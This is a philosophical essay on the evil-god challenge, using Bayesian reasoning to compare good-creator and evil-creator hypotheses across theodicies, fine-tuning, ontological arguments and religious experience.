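The objection is partly right, because suffering doubles the probability of theism with life after death, from 0.10 to 0.20, and so is evidence for this believer's view. But it also halves the probability of theism as a whole, from 0.50 to 0.25. Theism with life after death can be true only if theism is, so its probability cannot exceed 0.25. Draper gives this reply, and Perrine and Wykstra think it is correct.

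Perrine and Wykstra don't conclude that theists should stick to bare theism. Scientists make vague ideas testable by adding detail to them, and sometimes find independent evidence for the details. Perrine and Wykstra imagine two physicists in about 1880, one who thinks matter is continuous and one who thinks it consists of tiny grains. Each time people learn to cut matter more finely, they find they can still cut it wherever they like. The first physicist expected this and the second had some reason to doubt it, so the cutting seems to favour continuous matter. Then Lord Rayleigh calculates that a film of olive oil on a pond is about a billionth of a metre thick, so any grains must be far too small for anyone to cut between them. This rules out the versions of the grain theory with larger grains, and the results of the cutting are just what we would expect if one of the remaining versions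 is true.

A theist would need to make a comparable discovery by finding evidence, other than the suffering itself, that D is probable if theism is true. If such evidence raised P(D|T) from 0.2 to 0.9, then P(E|T) would rise from 0.20 to 0.725, and the suffering would slightly favour theism over the rival. Perrine and Wykstra only sketch how to look for doctrines of this kind. They also argue that critics cannot say how badly theism fits the suffering until they know which versions of theism are the most probable. That seems right, but as Climenhaga argues in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, a theist who gives up on estimating these probabilities will struggle to say how probable theism is.

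Philosophers disagree about how much independent support an addition needs. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* argues that the philosopher Elliott Sober restricts auxiliary hypotheses so severely that he would have to reject clearly valid everyday reasoning. The weighted average doesn't require a strict rule, because a poorly supported addition gets a small weight.

### How to count the possibilities

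I have assumed that we can say how probable each policy or purpose is. Huemer relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them, but this principle has a well-known problem.

Suppose we know only that someone took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If all durations are equally probable, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But the driver's average speed must have been between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and if all speeds are equally probable, the chance is 2/3.

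Huemer's answer is 2/3, because the speed explains the duration and not the other way round. For the same reason, he prefers to spread the probability over the scientists' purposes and equipment rather than over the brain's experiences. He has no complete theory of when the principle applies, but he doesn't think he needs one, since the vat hypothesis does badly whichever of these ways the probability is spread. A sceptic who thinks another way of dividing the possibilities would save it has to produce one.

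The economist Bryan Caplan accepts that the stipulation makes the vat hypothesis less probable, but asks why the resulting probability should be low, since people in fiction mostly use brains in vats to simulate reality. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, replies that stories like *The Matrix* feature perfect simulations because they make a good story, and that only a tiny range of the scientists' possible motives and abilities would lead to a perfect simulation.

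This defence is weaker when we compare creators. The evil creator's hundred policies were only an illustration, and someone else might divide its options into three: torture, happiness and a mixture. Our world is a mixture, so its likelihood would be 1/3 instead of 0.01. A fair comparison would divide the good creator's options just as coarsely, and the ratio between the two likelihoods might change. The gap between static and an ordinary life is so wide that any sensible way of counting favours the same hypothesis. Nobody has shown that the gap between a good creator and an evil one is nearly as wide, so how we count could decide the result.

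Bradley sets aside Huemer's argument about likelihoods for a different reason. He defines both the real-world hypothesis and its sceptical rival to entail our precise evidence, so both likelihoods are 1 and only the priors are left to compare. Huemer can accept this, since these are narrow hypotheses and he thinks the narrow vat has a low prior. The identity also limits the sceptic's response, because anyone who gives the narrow vat a high prior must think both that we are quite likely to be brains in vats and that the scientists would be quite likely to simulate an ordinary life. But Bradley's setup does show that the argument depends on judgments we make before looking at the evidence.

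A low prior for one narrow hypothesis is also little reason to think that the family it belongs to is improbable. In Bradley's endless series of worlds, each world with simulations is less probable than the one without any, but together they may be more probable than that one. Similarly, each detailed story about an evil creator may be very improbable even if an evil creator is not.

### Whether theists pay less

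Huemer thinks popular appeals to God are uncomfortably like the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. Whatever the laws of nature had been, and even if events had been random, people could have said just as plausibly that God made things that way. A theist can avoid this by arguing that a good God would create only a good world. Huemer considers this reply reasonable, but it makes the problem of evil more pressing, because theism then leads us not to expect some worlds, and ours may be one of them.

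Draper (2008), in *Collins' Case for Cosmic Design*, describes a similar choice for people who argue that someone designed the universe. A designer with unspecified motives has a higher prior probability than a perfectly good one, but only the second gives us some reason to expect intelligent life. Draper objects to using the vague hypothesis for its prior and the specific one for its predictions. For the evil creator above, that would mean multiplying the prior of 0.1 by the likelihood of 1, which gives a result a hundred times too high.

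Collins argues that making theism more specific lowers its probability relatively little. He says that a hypothesis suffers from "probabilistic tension" when one part of it is very improbable given the rest. For example, a defence lawyer might claim that the defendant is innocent and that someone with almost identical fingerprints handled the murder weapon. This explains the fingerprints, but two people extremely rarely have such similar ones. Collins finds the same fault in the hypothesis that there is only one universe, that nothing explains it, and that it happens to permit life. He finds much less tension in the hypothesis that God exists and wanted to create vulnerable moral agents, because a perfectly free and all-knowing God would want whatever is good, and the existence of such agents may be good overall. However, Collins admits that without an adequate theodicy it isn't clear that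 a reality containing them is better than one without them. If it isn't better, adding this aim may make theism much less probable after all.

What matters is therefore how the costs compare. If H₁ with A₁ and H₂ with A₂ both entail the evidence, the odds between them are

[P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(A₁|H₁) / P(A₂|H₂)].

When the two additions are equally probable, each given its own hypothesis, the second ratio is 1, so the additions favour neither hypothesis. Chen (2020) argues in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* that physics contains a case like this. Ice melts in hot coffee and never forms there, and most physicists who discuss the matter trace this to a highly ordered state at the beginning of the universe. A rival theory is that our surroundings are a chance fluctuation in a universe that is mostly in equilibrium. Chen argues that both theories need an extra assumption about when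 in the universe's history we exist, and that with suitable assumptions they give our present evidence exactly the same probability. If the two assumptions are equally reasonable, the fluctuation theory's need for one is no reason to favour its rival.

Just as a theist has to explain why a good creator would permit inherited disease, a defender of an evil creator has to explain why it would permit music, and can likewise offer a reason. Comparing these explanations favours theism only if the theist's is more probable given a good creator than the defender's is given an evil one.

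An evil creator that perfectly imitates a good one is less probable at the outset than an evil creator in general, because it must always do exactly what a good creator would do. Suppose that good and evil creators began equally probable, and that one evil creator in a thousand would behave like this. The good creator is then a thousand times as probable as the imitator, and no observation will change that ratio. The other 999 in every thousand evil creators would not always act as a good one would, so their probability relative to the good creator depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the mixture of good and evil we find.

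## Is an evil creator as well supported as a good one?

Most people reject the idea of an evil creator at once, and many would object that the world seems to contain too much love, laughter and music for a malicious being with unlimited power to have made it. Philosophers call this the problem of good, the reverse of the problem of evil. Since the 1960s, several philosophers have argued that anyone who thinks the good in the world rules out an evil creator should also think that suffering rules out a good one.

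### From Madden and Hare to Law

Edward Madden and Peter Hare raised the problem of good in *Evil and the Concept of God* (1968). Theists would like the problem of evil to have a solution and the problem of good to have none. *An Exploration of the Evil-god Challenge* (Lancaster-Thomas, 2020) recounts Madden and Hare's conclusion that theists cannot have both. If neither problem has a solution, the problem of evil threatens belief in a good creator. If both have one, theists still have to explain why they prefer the good creator to the evil one. Madden and Hare regarded all this as whimsical speculation.

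Steven Cahn took the idea of an evil creator more seriously in 1977. According to Futility Closet's *The Problem of Good* (2025), Cahn argued that someone who believes in an all-powerful Demon can plausibly explain the good in the world only by claiming that every good thing, including sunsets and Socrates' free will, is logically necessary for the worst world the Demon could have made. Cahn found this exactly as improbable as the claim that the greatest possible good requires bubonic plague and Hitler's free will. Unless one side could produce further evidence, he thought it reasonable to conclude that neither the Demon nor God exists.

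In *The Devil's Advocate* (1989), Millican complained that nearly all arguments for God assume that proving a Supreme Being is enough to prove God. In *God, the Demon, and the Status of Theodicies* (1990), Stein listed some replies that a believer in the Demon could borrow from theists, such as that good provides a necessary contrast to evil. Christopher New asked in 1993 why no tradition of belief in an evil god had developed, and suggested that the idea is less appealing emotionally than belief in a good god, but no less reasonable. Stephen Law developed the argument in the form most philosophers now discuss, and discovered Millican's paper only after a journal had accepted his own.

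### Law's challenge

In *The evil-god challenge*, Law (2010) asks theists to explain why a good creator is significantly more reasonable to believe in than an evil one. His argument begins with the problem of good. An evil creator might allow goods that are needed for greater evils, but not goods that serve no such purpose, which Law calls gratuitous in *A New Problem of Evil*. He argues that some of the world's love, laughter, ice cream and rainbows must surely be gratuitous, so we can dismiss the evil creator. But many atheists use the same reasoning against a good creator. For most of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, 30 to 50 per cent of children died before they were five, and animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before that. It is hard to believe that a good creator had an adequate reason for all of this suffering.

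Law's symmetry thesis is that the good-creator and evil-creator hypotheses are about equally reasonable. He pictures a set of scales for each hypothesis, with a pointer that moves between "highly reasonable" and "highly unreasonable" as we add considerations to either side. The existence and apparent design of the universe affect both pointers alike, because an evil creator would explain them too. Theists can offer theodicies to explain evil, but a defender of the evil creator can reverse them to explain good, and either side can appeal to reasons beyond human understanding. If the two pointers end up in roughly the same place, and the evil creator's is at "highly unreasonable", then so is the good creator's.

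Page and Baker-Hytch put the argument in terms of probability. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the creator is good, H₂ the hypothesis that the creator is evil, and E all our evidence.

1. H₁ and H₂ are approximately symmetrical.
2. If two hypotheses are approximately symmetrical, they are about equally probable given E.
3. So P(H₁|E) ≈ P(H₂|E).
4. P(H₂|E) is very low.
5. So P(H₁|E) is very low.

They divide the first premise into three claims. Intrinsic symmetry means that the two ideas are about equally plausible and coherent in themselves. Natural-theology symmetry means that the evidence people usually cite for a creator, such as fine-tuning and consciousness, supports both about equally. Theodicy symmetry means that most of the significant theodicies have reversals that are about as plausible. These claims correspond to three factors in the odds form of Bayes' theorem. If N is the usual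 evidence for a creator and W is the world's mixture of good and evil, then

P(H₁|N and W) / P(H₂|N and W) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(N|H₁) / P(N|H₂)] × [P(W|H₁ and N) / P(W|H₂ and N)].

Page and Baker-Hytch hold that Law's challenge needs all three symmetries, and that theists can meet it by breaking any one of them. The formula requires slightly less of Law's challenge, because only the product has to be close to 1. If a good creator were three times as probable to begin with, but the mixture of good and evil were three times as probable given an evil creator as given a good one, the two creators would still be equally probable. John Collins (not the Collins who defends the fine-tuning argument) relies on this sort of compensation in *The evil-god challenge: extended and defended* (2018). He concedes a modest asymmetry in theism's favour but thinks that others offset it.

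Law claims only a rough symmetry. The hypothesis that a thousand elves live in Swindon is simpler than the hypothesis that each of them also has a fairy on its head, but this is no reason to believe in the elves. The comparison works only because both hypotheses are so improbable. Suppose a good creator is ten times as probable as an evil one. If the evil creator has a probability of 0.0001, the good one has only 0.001, but if the evil creator has a probability of 0.05, the good one has 0.5. Without the fourth premise, a rough symmetry may leave theism quite probable.

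### Theodicies and their reversals

The first four reversals below are Law's, and John Collins adds the last two.

| Theme | Why a good creator might permit evil | Why an evil creator might permit good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free will | Kindness is worth more when people choose it, though some choose cruelty | Cruelty is worse when people choose it, though some choose kindness |
| Character | Suffering helps people to grow and to feel compassion | Happiness gives people something to lose, and others something to envy |
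| Laws of nature | Regular laws let people help each other, but also cause earthquakes | Regular laws let people harm each other, but also produce rainbows |
| Life after death | Endless happiness will outweigh our suffering | Endless torment will outweigh our happiness |
| Justice | Some people deserve to suffer | Some people enjoy goods they don't deserve |
| Test of faith | Suffering tests people's trust in the creator | Good makes belief in an evil creator irrational, and irrationality is bad |

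The appeal to laws of nature works almost as well for an evil creator as for a good one. You have to know what fire does to cook someone a meal, but Law points out that you need the same knowledge to pour petrol through their letter box and light it. A world with regular laws is useful to either creator, so this theodicy gives us no reason to prefer one.

The reversal about character works well for goods we lose. Young people have fit bodies that will slowly fail them, and parents suffer more from a child's death because they love the child. But it does little to explain why someone would be kind and contented for ninety years and then die in her sleep. The original theodicy has similar gaps. A baby who dies of an infection cannot grow through the experience, and Law says that animals presumably don't need to build character.

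Compensation after death is a weak explanation whether the creator is good or evil. Endless happiness might outweigh the suffering in life, and endless torment might outweigh the pleasure, but neither explains why a mixed life comes first. A creator who planned either one could have started it at birth, so there must be a further reason for the delay, probably one of the other explanations in the table.

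John Collins also considers why an evil creator might send some people to heaven, and suggests that nothing could be more unjust than eternal bliss for the wicked. He borrows an argument from Theodore Sider, who observes that qualities like kindness and generosity come in degrees. Any line between those who go to heaven and those who go to hell will almost certainly give utterly different fates to two people who are nearly identical morally. Collins thinks this suits an evil creator better than a good one. He may be right, but the argument counts against a particular doctrine of heaven and hell that many versions of theism don't include.

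His reversal of justice explains only part of what it needs to. A creator who loved injustice would have a motive for letting a murderer enjoy a comfortable retirement, but not for letting a generous person be happy, since that is roughly what justice requires. Similarly, the theodicy of punishment does not explain why people suffer without deserving it.

Collins thinks the test of faith works better for an evil creator than for a good one. He takes an example from Jeremy Koons, in which the boxer Evander Holyfield suddenly beats you up to find out how well you box, and pays you afterwards if you pass. Holyfield would be wrong to do this without your consent, and a good creator would seem to be wrong to test people's faith by making them suffer. An evil creator would have no such scruples. It might want people to worship it irrationally, and could arrange this by putting enough good in the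 world to make belief in an evil creator unreasonable. But as Collins himself says, few people believe in an evil god, so if the world's goods were meant to encourage irrational worship of one, they have mostly failed.

Some theodicies are difficult to reverse. One says that evil entered the world through the sin of the first humans. Thomas Vernon has proposed a matching doctrine of "original virtue", in which the first humans eat from a Tree of Goodness. Lancaster-Thomas accepts that no genuine source supports this doctrine, whereas theists can point to a scripture. How much this helps theists depends on how much independent reason there is to trust the scripture.

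Defenders of an evil creator may seem to choose its aims to suit each explanation, saying that it wants suffering in one, injustice in the next and irrationality in a third. John Collins calls this a very legitimate objection, but adds that theists do the same when they say that God wants people to be virtuous, or faithful, or happy, or to get what they deserve. Neither side has shown that the aims it proposes are much more probable, given its creator's character, than the other side's are, given the character of theirs.

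### Free will and torture-world

Page and Baker-Hytch think free will breaks the symmetry between a good creator and an evil one. On their view, a good creator wants love more than almost anything else, and creatures without free will cannot love, so it has to give them freedom and accept the risk that they will misuse it. An evil creator has no comparable need. It could put people in what they call torture-world, where nobody has free will, everyone is in constant pain, and each person watches a screen showing family members in the same condition. Everyone they asked would much rather live in a mixed world like ours. They also imagine a senior evil deity inspecting our world and being appalled that its maker gave people the freedom to improve it.

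Law replies that puppets can behave unpleasantly but cannot be wicked, so an evil creator needs free creatures if it wants real depravity. Page and Baker-Hytch doubt that a being who cared more about its creatures' guilt than about their pain would be perfectly evil. They accept that a world with free will might contain more evil in total, but think an evil creator would still choose the world its creatures would least like to be in.

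If freedom is good in itself, then granting it conflicts with an evil creator's aims in a way that it doesn't conflict with a good creator's, as Law admits. John Collins denies that freedom is good in itself, arguing, like Kant, that only a good will is good unconditionally. He adds that freedom can make a victim's position worse, as in *Sophie's Choice*, where a doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and she later kills herself out of guilt.

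Much of this dispute depends on whether an evil creator would try to make things as bad as possible. Page and Baker-Hytch assume it would, but don't think a good creator has to maximise happiness. The theist Robert Adams defended the second claim. He argued that there may be no best possible world, because every world could be better, and that a gracious creator might love imperfect creatures instead of making only angels. Collins applies both points to an evil creator. If every world could be worse, people could ask why theirs wasn't worse whichever world an evil creator made. And a being whose worst vice was hatred of the good would need creatures with some good in them to hate. Page and Baker-Hytch suggest at one point that an evil creator would make only worlds above some threshold of evil. If that is the only requirement, they need to show that our world falls below that threshold, and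 it isn't obvious how they could.

Another argument compares torture-world with bliss-world, where nobody has free will either but everyone feels intense pleasure and contentment at every moment. Many people would hesitate to give up a bittersweet life, in which their choices make a difference, for passive bliss. Almost nobody would hesitate to choose a mixed life over torture-world. On this argument, an evil creator has a much stronger reason to prefer torture-world to our world than a good creator has to prefer bliss-world, so the mixture of good and evil we observe is stronger evidence against an evil creator than against a good one.

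This has some force, but the result depends on which life people imagine in the mixed world, and they are likely to picture one like their own. If they had to choose between bliss-world and a life drawn at random from human history, with a 30 to 50 per cent chance of dying before the age of five, fewer would hesitate to choose bliss-world. The good creator would then have a stronger reason to make it. Almost everyone would still prefer the random life to torture-world, so some asymmetry might remain, but it would be smaller than in the original comparison.

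### If an evil creator is impossible

Some theists argue that there could not be an evil creator, for example because evil is only an absence of good. Law thinks that his challenge would survive such a proof, because we can still ask how reasonable belief in an evil creator would be without it. If that belief would be highly unreasonable because of all the good in the world, theists still have to explain why the evil in the world doesn't count equally against a good creator. Lancaster-Thomas supports this with a story about Susan, who thinks that a unicorn made some tracks. Steve mocks her by suggesting that they were made by a werewolf that has never had human form. Susan may be right that such a werewolf is impossible, but that doesn't support her belief in the unicorn.

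Page and Baker-Hytch object that Law now needs two claims about how much good there is. The world must contain too much good for an evil creator to have made it, but it must not contain far more good than evil. If it did, the problem of good would be harder to solve than the problem of evil, and the theodicies and their reversals would no longer balance. Law supports the first claim by saying that most people find it obvious. But when some theists say it is obvious that good outweighs evil, he replies that others find the opposite obvious, and that subjective estimates carry little weight. Page and Baker-Hytch think this is inconsistent, especially since theists who share the first intuition will tend to have the second too. They also question whether the amount of good is why people reject an evil creator. In their informal survey of about 60 theist philosophers, only three gave it as their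 main reason.

Law can fairly reply that it is easier to see that the world contains plenty of good than to judge whether it contains more good than evil, just as you can see that a jar contains plenty of red beans without knowing whether it contains more red beans than blue ones. But plenty of good is not necessarily too much for an evil creator. Whether it is too much depends on how plausible the reversed theodicies are, which try to explain why an evil creator would allow good. Law finds them absurd, but Page and Baker-Hytch don't. The survey was small and covered only philosophers, though Page and Baker-Hytch note that nobody has produced evidence that other theists think differently.

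Law could instead guarantee that the world contains too much good for an evil creator by assuming that this creator cares above all about making us suffer, which predicts torture-world. But to be fair, he would then have to assume that the good creator cares above all about our pleasure, and most theists never believed in such a creator.

It is hard to say whether good outweighs evil. Alexander Pruss, a theist, claims that there is much more good than evil in the human world. Schopenhauer, whom John Collins quotes, observed that we don't notice the health of our whole body, only the place where the shoe pinches. That would lead us to underestimate how well things are going. But people may also forget how bad their pain felt once it has stopped, which would lead them to underestimate the evil. It is also unclear how to weigh the lives of animals, or of the many children who died too young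 to report on theirs.

Even if Law is right that the challenge survives when an evil creator is impossible, it becomes less powerful. An impossible rival doesn't limit theism's probability, as an equally probable one would by keeping it to one half at most. The comparison can still show theists that they treat good as decisive evidence against an evil creator but excuse evil when they consider a good one. But it is then a vivid way of presenting the ordinary problem of evil, and it persuades only people who reject an evil creator because of the good in the world.

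### Both improbable, or neither favoured?

Lancaster-Thomas distinguishes strong versions of the evil-god challenge from a weak one. Cahn, Law and John Collins defend strong versions, according to which we should reject both a good creator and an evil one. The weak version, which Lancaster-Thomas associates with New, is that both hypotheses may be reasonable but we have no good grounds for choosing between them.

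The weak conclusion requires only the symmetry thesis, but the strong one also requires the evil creator to be very improbable, for a reason that applies equally to the good one. The amount of good in the world might provide such a reason, because the amount of evil might count just as heavily against a good creator. A proof that evil is merely an absence of good would not provide one, because it would make only the evil creator improbable.

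Page and Baker-Hytch describe someone who could accept the symmetry and reject the strong conclusion. This person thinks they have excellent evidence for an all-powerful creator, but cannot tell whether it is good or evil. Evil counts against a good creator as much as good counts against an evil one. Neither outweighs the evidence that some creator exists, so the person looks for explanations of whichever fact doesn't fit, as a detective would with an anomalous clue. Such a person would not find the reversed theodicies ridiculous.

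Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that there is either a perfectly good creator or a perfectly evil one. If the two are equally probable, each has a probability of 0.45. An atheist who gives the pair a combined probability of 0.02 should give each 0.01. Both people accept the symmetry thesis, but only the atheist can conclude that a good creator is very improbable. The thesis does not determine which of them is right, because that depends on how strong the evidence is for a creator of either kind. The first person is still in an awkward position for a theist, since on these figures theism is more likely to be false than true.

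Morriston's conclusion lies between the two. If indifference predicts the mixture of good and evil much better than perfect goodness or perfect malice does, we have a reason not to accept that the creator is perfectly good or perfectly malicious. We need not call either view absurd, and may suspend judgment altogether. This argument doesn't require good and evil creators to be equally probable, because a good creator could be several times as probable as an evil one and still be less probable than an indifferent one.

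## Do the arguments for a creator show that it is good?

An argument can prove that the universe has a first cause without showing that this cause is good, or even that it has a mind. Thomas Aquinas ended his proofs of an unchanged changer, a first cause and a necessary being by remarking that everyone understands this to be God. Millican objects that the proofs don't show that this being is alive, let alone good. Aquinas's defenders point out that he discussed God's nature later. Byerly (2018), in *From a Necessary Being to a Perfect Being*, calls the missing step the "gap problem".

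Some philosophers, such as Gale and Pruss (1999), deliberately argue for a creator without claiming to show that it is perfectly good. Their *A New Cosmological Argument* argues from the existence of the universe to a necessary being that people could fittingly worship and obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* points out that suffering is no objection to a first cause with no established link to power, knowledge or goodness, but that such a cause gives us no reason for hope either.

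The existence of a first cause cannot favour a good creator over an evil one, because both hypotheses entail it and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Byerly argues that the best explanation of why a necessary being exists necessarily is that it is perfect. An evil creator would not be perfect, so if Byerly is right, the being's necessity is a sign of goodness. But the argument works only if having every perfection explains necessary existence better than having every perfection except kindness, and it is hard to see what kindness adds to the explanation.

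Evidence favors a good creator over an evil one only if a good creator would be more likely to produce it. The most popular candidates for such evidence are fine-tuning and consciousness.

### The two cooks

Defenders of the fine-tuning argument appeal to the conditions at the Big Bang as well as to the physical constants. In *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, Donahue cites Luke Barnes, a defender of the argument, who estimates that the probability of a life-permitting universe is 1 in 10¹³⁶ if there is no creator. The argument from consciousness is similar. If a physical universe could easily have contained no minds, then minds are more likely to exist if a creator wanted them.

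Barnes's enormous number matters when we compare a creator with no creator, but we don't need it to compare a good creator with an evil one. For that, we need only the probability of a life-permitting universe given each.

Page and Baker-Hytch use a story about two cooks to explain how such evidence could reveal a creator's character. You know that either Derek or Laura made your dinner, and since both like cooking, you start at even odds. You then find that the dish contains meat that took a lot of work to prepare. Laura hates preparing meat and avoids it whenever she can, so the cook was probably Derek. If Derek makes dishes like this 30 per cent of the time and Laura 3 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the odds are now 10 to 1 in Derek's favour.

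Page and Baker-Hytch think that conscious life is like the meat. They appeal to the old idea that goodness tends to share itself, so a perfectly good being would very probably create something. It would make only worlds with enough good in them, and most of those would contain conscious creatures, since moral goods need someone conscious to realise them. Love would be another reason to create such creatures. On Aquinas's account, to love someone is to want what is good for them and to be united with them. A loving creator would therefore want others to exist, much as some couples want children, and only a conscious being could appreciate its love.

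Neil Manson doubts that a perfect being would have any reason to create, because if God already has infinite value, adding people does not increase the total. Donahue replies that God might create people for their own sake, so that they can be happy, out of generosity rather than obligation. This seems a fair answer, since people who give presents are not usually trying to increase total value.

Page and Baker-Hytch suspect that an evil creator would be less keen to create. A wholly evil being might hate even itself, and might prefer to remain alone or destroy itself rather than make anything. They also consider the suggestion that it would make people in order to hate them. But if love is a desire for someone's good and for union with them, hatred may be a desire for their harm and for distance from them, and the best way to stay distant from someone may be never to let them exist.

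A creator that wants to hurt people would also have a reason to make them. Millican imagines one that values hatred, misery and destruction. It would need creatures who can suffer, who understand their surroundings well enough to wreck them, and who tolerate their neighbours well enough to form mobs and armies. It would therefore want stable laws of nature and conscious minds, just as a good creator would. Someone who hates a person may also seek them out rather than avoid them, as some stalkers do. Page and Baker-Hytch accept that an evil creator might make people in order to harm them. They claim only that an evil creator is less likely to do this than a good creator is to make people to love.

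Even if they are right, the difference may be small. Suppose an evil creator is equally likely to be a recluse, who makes nobody, or a torturer, who certainly makes victims. The probability of conscious creatures given an evil creator is then 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is at most 2, even if a good creator would certainly make conscious creatures. A ratio of 3 requires an evil creator to have at most a one in three chance of making anyone conscious. It is hard to be confident of that, especially for someone who also expects an evil creator to make torture-world.

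### What would a designer want?

Some philosophers doubt that we can estimate these probabilities at all. Jan Narveson says that a super-creator could have made the universe no matter what it was like. Graham Oppy thinks the bare hypothesis that an intelligent being designed a universe implies very little about what that universe would contain. Donahue suggests on their behalf that, for all we know, such a being might prefer a single iron atom, or fourteen argon atoms scattered across billions of light years of empty space.

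Defenders of fine-tuning reply that this proves too much. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell the Nicene Creed, we would surely have some evidence for God, but we couldn't have any if we knew nothing about what God might do. Donahue agrees that complete scepticism fails, but points out that its failure gives us no reason to expect a life-permitting universe. It also isn't enough that such a universe is improbable by chance. Any three particular poker hands are as improbable as three particular royal flushes, but we suspect the dealer of cheating only when the flushes turn up, because we know what cheats want.

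Donahue's own answer develops an argument by Michael Rota. Intelligent life is objectively valuable and three iron atoms are not, so we can see a powerful reason to create life and no comparable reason to create the atoms. When we can see such a reason for an agent to do something, we should assign more than a negligible probability to the agent doing it. That probability need not be large. If there is one chance in a billion that anything is objectively valuable, and one in a billion that a designer would make life if so, life still has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸, far higher than 1 in 10¹³⁶.

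Donahue offers this argument both for a perfectly good designer and for one whose character we don't know. The second version doesn't need to assume that the designer is good, because a minute chance that the designer cares about value is enough to beat Barnes's figure. But the claim that an unknown designer would *probably* make life because life is valuable requires assuming that designers usually care about value, which comes close to assuming that they are good.

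Donahue considers the objection that a designer might simply like iron atoms. If we found the first thousand digits of π in the radiation left over from the Big Bang, we would infer that a mind had put them there, without worrying that it might take no interest in mathematics. Donahue thinks that the value of life supports a similar inference. The comparison helps to show that we can recognise the work of an unfamiliar mind, but it doesn't show that such a mind would want to promote what is valuable, since a blackmailer can understand how much someone's family matters to them and still exploit it.

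An evil creator that knew everything would know that people are valuable, and might want to ruin their lives for that very reason. Even if the probability that such a creator would make life were only one in a billion, it would explain fine-tuning far better than chance does. The fine-tuning argument provides less evidence about the designer's character when it assumes less about the designer's aims.

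Draper raises the further difficulty that the universe may contain more bad than good, perhaps because of the long history of animal suffering. If it does, a good designer would have had reason not to make it. Donahue replies that we can't judge the universe's total value because we may be seeing only a tiny fraction of reality. That may be true, but a theist who says so cannot also argue that the universe is obviously valuable enough to suggest a good creator rather than an evil one.

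A creator also had no need to make life physical. Manson points out that if God is a mind without a body, there could be other such minds, and Neil Sinhababu imagines laws of nature under which two electrons could fall in love. Donahue compares the choice of physical life to the exact position of a fingerprint on a gun. The position is equally surprising whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a jury can ignore it and ask whose fingerprint it is. We can likewise ignore the choice of physical life when we compare good and evil creators, provided that neither has more use for bodies. Perhaps neither does, since bodies let people hug each other and also stab each other.

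### Ontological arguments and their parodies

Ontological arguments try to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. In the eleventh century, Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that if such a being existed only in our minds, we could conceive of a greater one that existed in reality, which would contradict the definition. Since Anselm took greatness to include goodness, his argument, if it worked, would show that God is good as well as that God exists.

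Millican's parody defines an evil creator as that than which nothing more *effectively* evil can be conceived, where a being is effectively evil if it can act on its malice. A being that exists only in our minds cannot act on anything, so a real murderer would be more effectively evil. By this reasoning, the evil creator must exist too. But two beings cannot both have unlimited power, so something must be wrong with this way of arguing.

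Page and Baker-Hytch reply that the parody threatens only simple versions of the argument. More recent versions, such as those by Yujin Nagasawa and by Alexander Pruss and Joshua Rasmussen, include reasons why they can't be reversed. Pruss and Rasmussen, for example, appeal to the nature of positive properties. Law has said that many theists don't find ontological arguments convincing, but as Page and Baker-Hytch observe, an unpopular argument may still be sound.

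An ontological argument can change the odds even if you doubt that it works. Suppose that, leaving such arguments aside, you give a good creator and an evil one a probability of 0.3 each, and that you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some ontological argument proves a good creator. The probability of a good creator is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and that of an evil creator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The odds in favour of a good creator over an evil one have risen from even to about 1.4 to 1. If you thought that a parody was just as likely to prove an evil creator, the odds would be even again.

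An ontological argument affects the prior odds, since it doesn't depend on observing anything. Calum Miller's *Why God is probably good* (2021) includes another argument about the prior odds. Page and Baker-Hytch report that Miller considers an evil creator in several ways a more complex hypothesis than a good one, and so less probable to begin with.

### Moral knowledge and religious experience

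Millican argues that an evil creator could also have given us our knowledge of right and wrong, which many theists think must come from a good one. On this argument, people are fully to blame for cruelty only if they know that it is wrong, so an evil creator that wanted real wickedness would have to give them that knowledge. They might then use it to become good, but Millican suggests that the creator could reduce this risk by making us selfish and by distorting our idea of virtue, so that people give their lives to empires and religious wars rather than to helping the starving.

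We have to explain, then, why people have patchy moral insight and strong temptations to ignore it. A good creator would need to give us some moral knowledge for almost any purpose it might have, whereas an evil creator would need to do so only if it cared about guilt as well as pain. Our moral knowledge therefore somewhat favours a good creator, though less than it would if people had always agreed that slavery was wrong.

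Pleasure raises a similar question. The Panpsycast's *Episode 131, 'In Defence of God's Goodness' with Jack Symes*, on Symes's book about the evil-god challenge, introduces the idea that delights we don't need for survival may be gifts from a benevolent creator. It also mentions the familiar reversal, in which an evil creator gives us these delights to make our suffering worse. Whichever explanation is better, anyone who counts unnecessary delights as evidence must also count unnecessary pains.

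Religious experience may seem like more direct evidence. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that the rest of the evidence makes theism about as probable as not, and that religious experience makes it more probable than not. He relies on what he calls the principle of credulity, that things are probably as they seem unless we have a special reason for doubt. On this principle, if many people have felt that God was present, God probably was.

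Jäger (2017), in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, objects that such experiences may also support rival explanations. Let T be theism, E the experience, and R a rival that would also explain it, such as a purely physical universe that produces brains prone to religious visions. If E makes R more probable, it makes the denial of R less probable:

P(not-R|E) < P(not-R).

Theism entails that R is false, so theism can't be more probable than not-R. Therefore

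P(T|E) ≤ P(not-R|E) < P(not-R).

If R had a probability of 0.6 before the experience, the experience cannot raise theism's probability as high as 0.4. The experience doesn't help us rule out R, so we need some other reason to think R is false.

The same reasoning applies if R is an evil creator that sends comforting visions. Suppose that a good creator starts with probability 0.4, this evil creator with 0.3, and no creator with 0.3. Suppose also that visions like those people report have probability 0.8 given either creator and 0.1 given none. After the visions, the probabilities are about 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05. Theism has become more probable, so Jäger's limit doesn't make religious experience worthless as evidence. But the odds of the good creator against the evil one are still 4 to 3.

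The limit applies only to rivals that the experience supports. In this example, visions are possible if there is no creator, but they make that hypothesis less probable because they are more likely under the other hypotheses. A critic could stipulate that the no-creator hypothesis includes the visions, but this more specific hypothesis would have a lower prior. A rival with a prior of 0.01 only keeps the probability of theism below 0.99.

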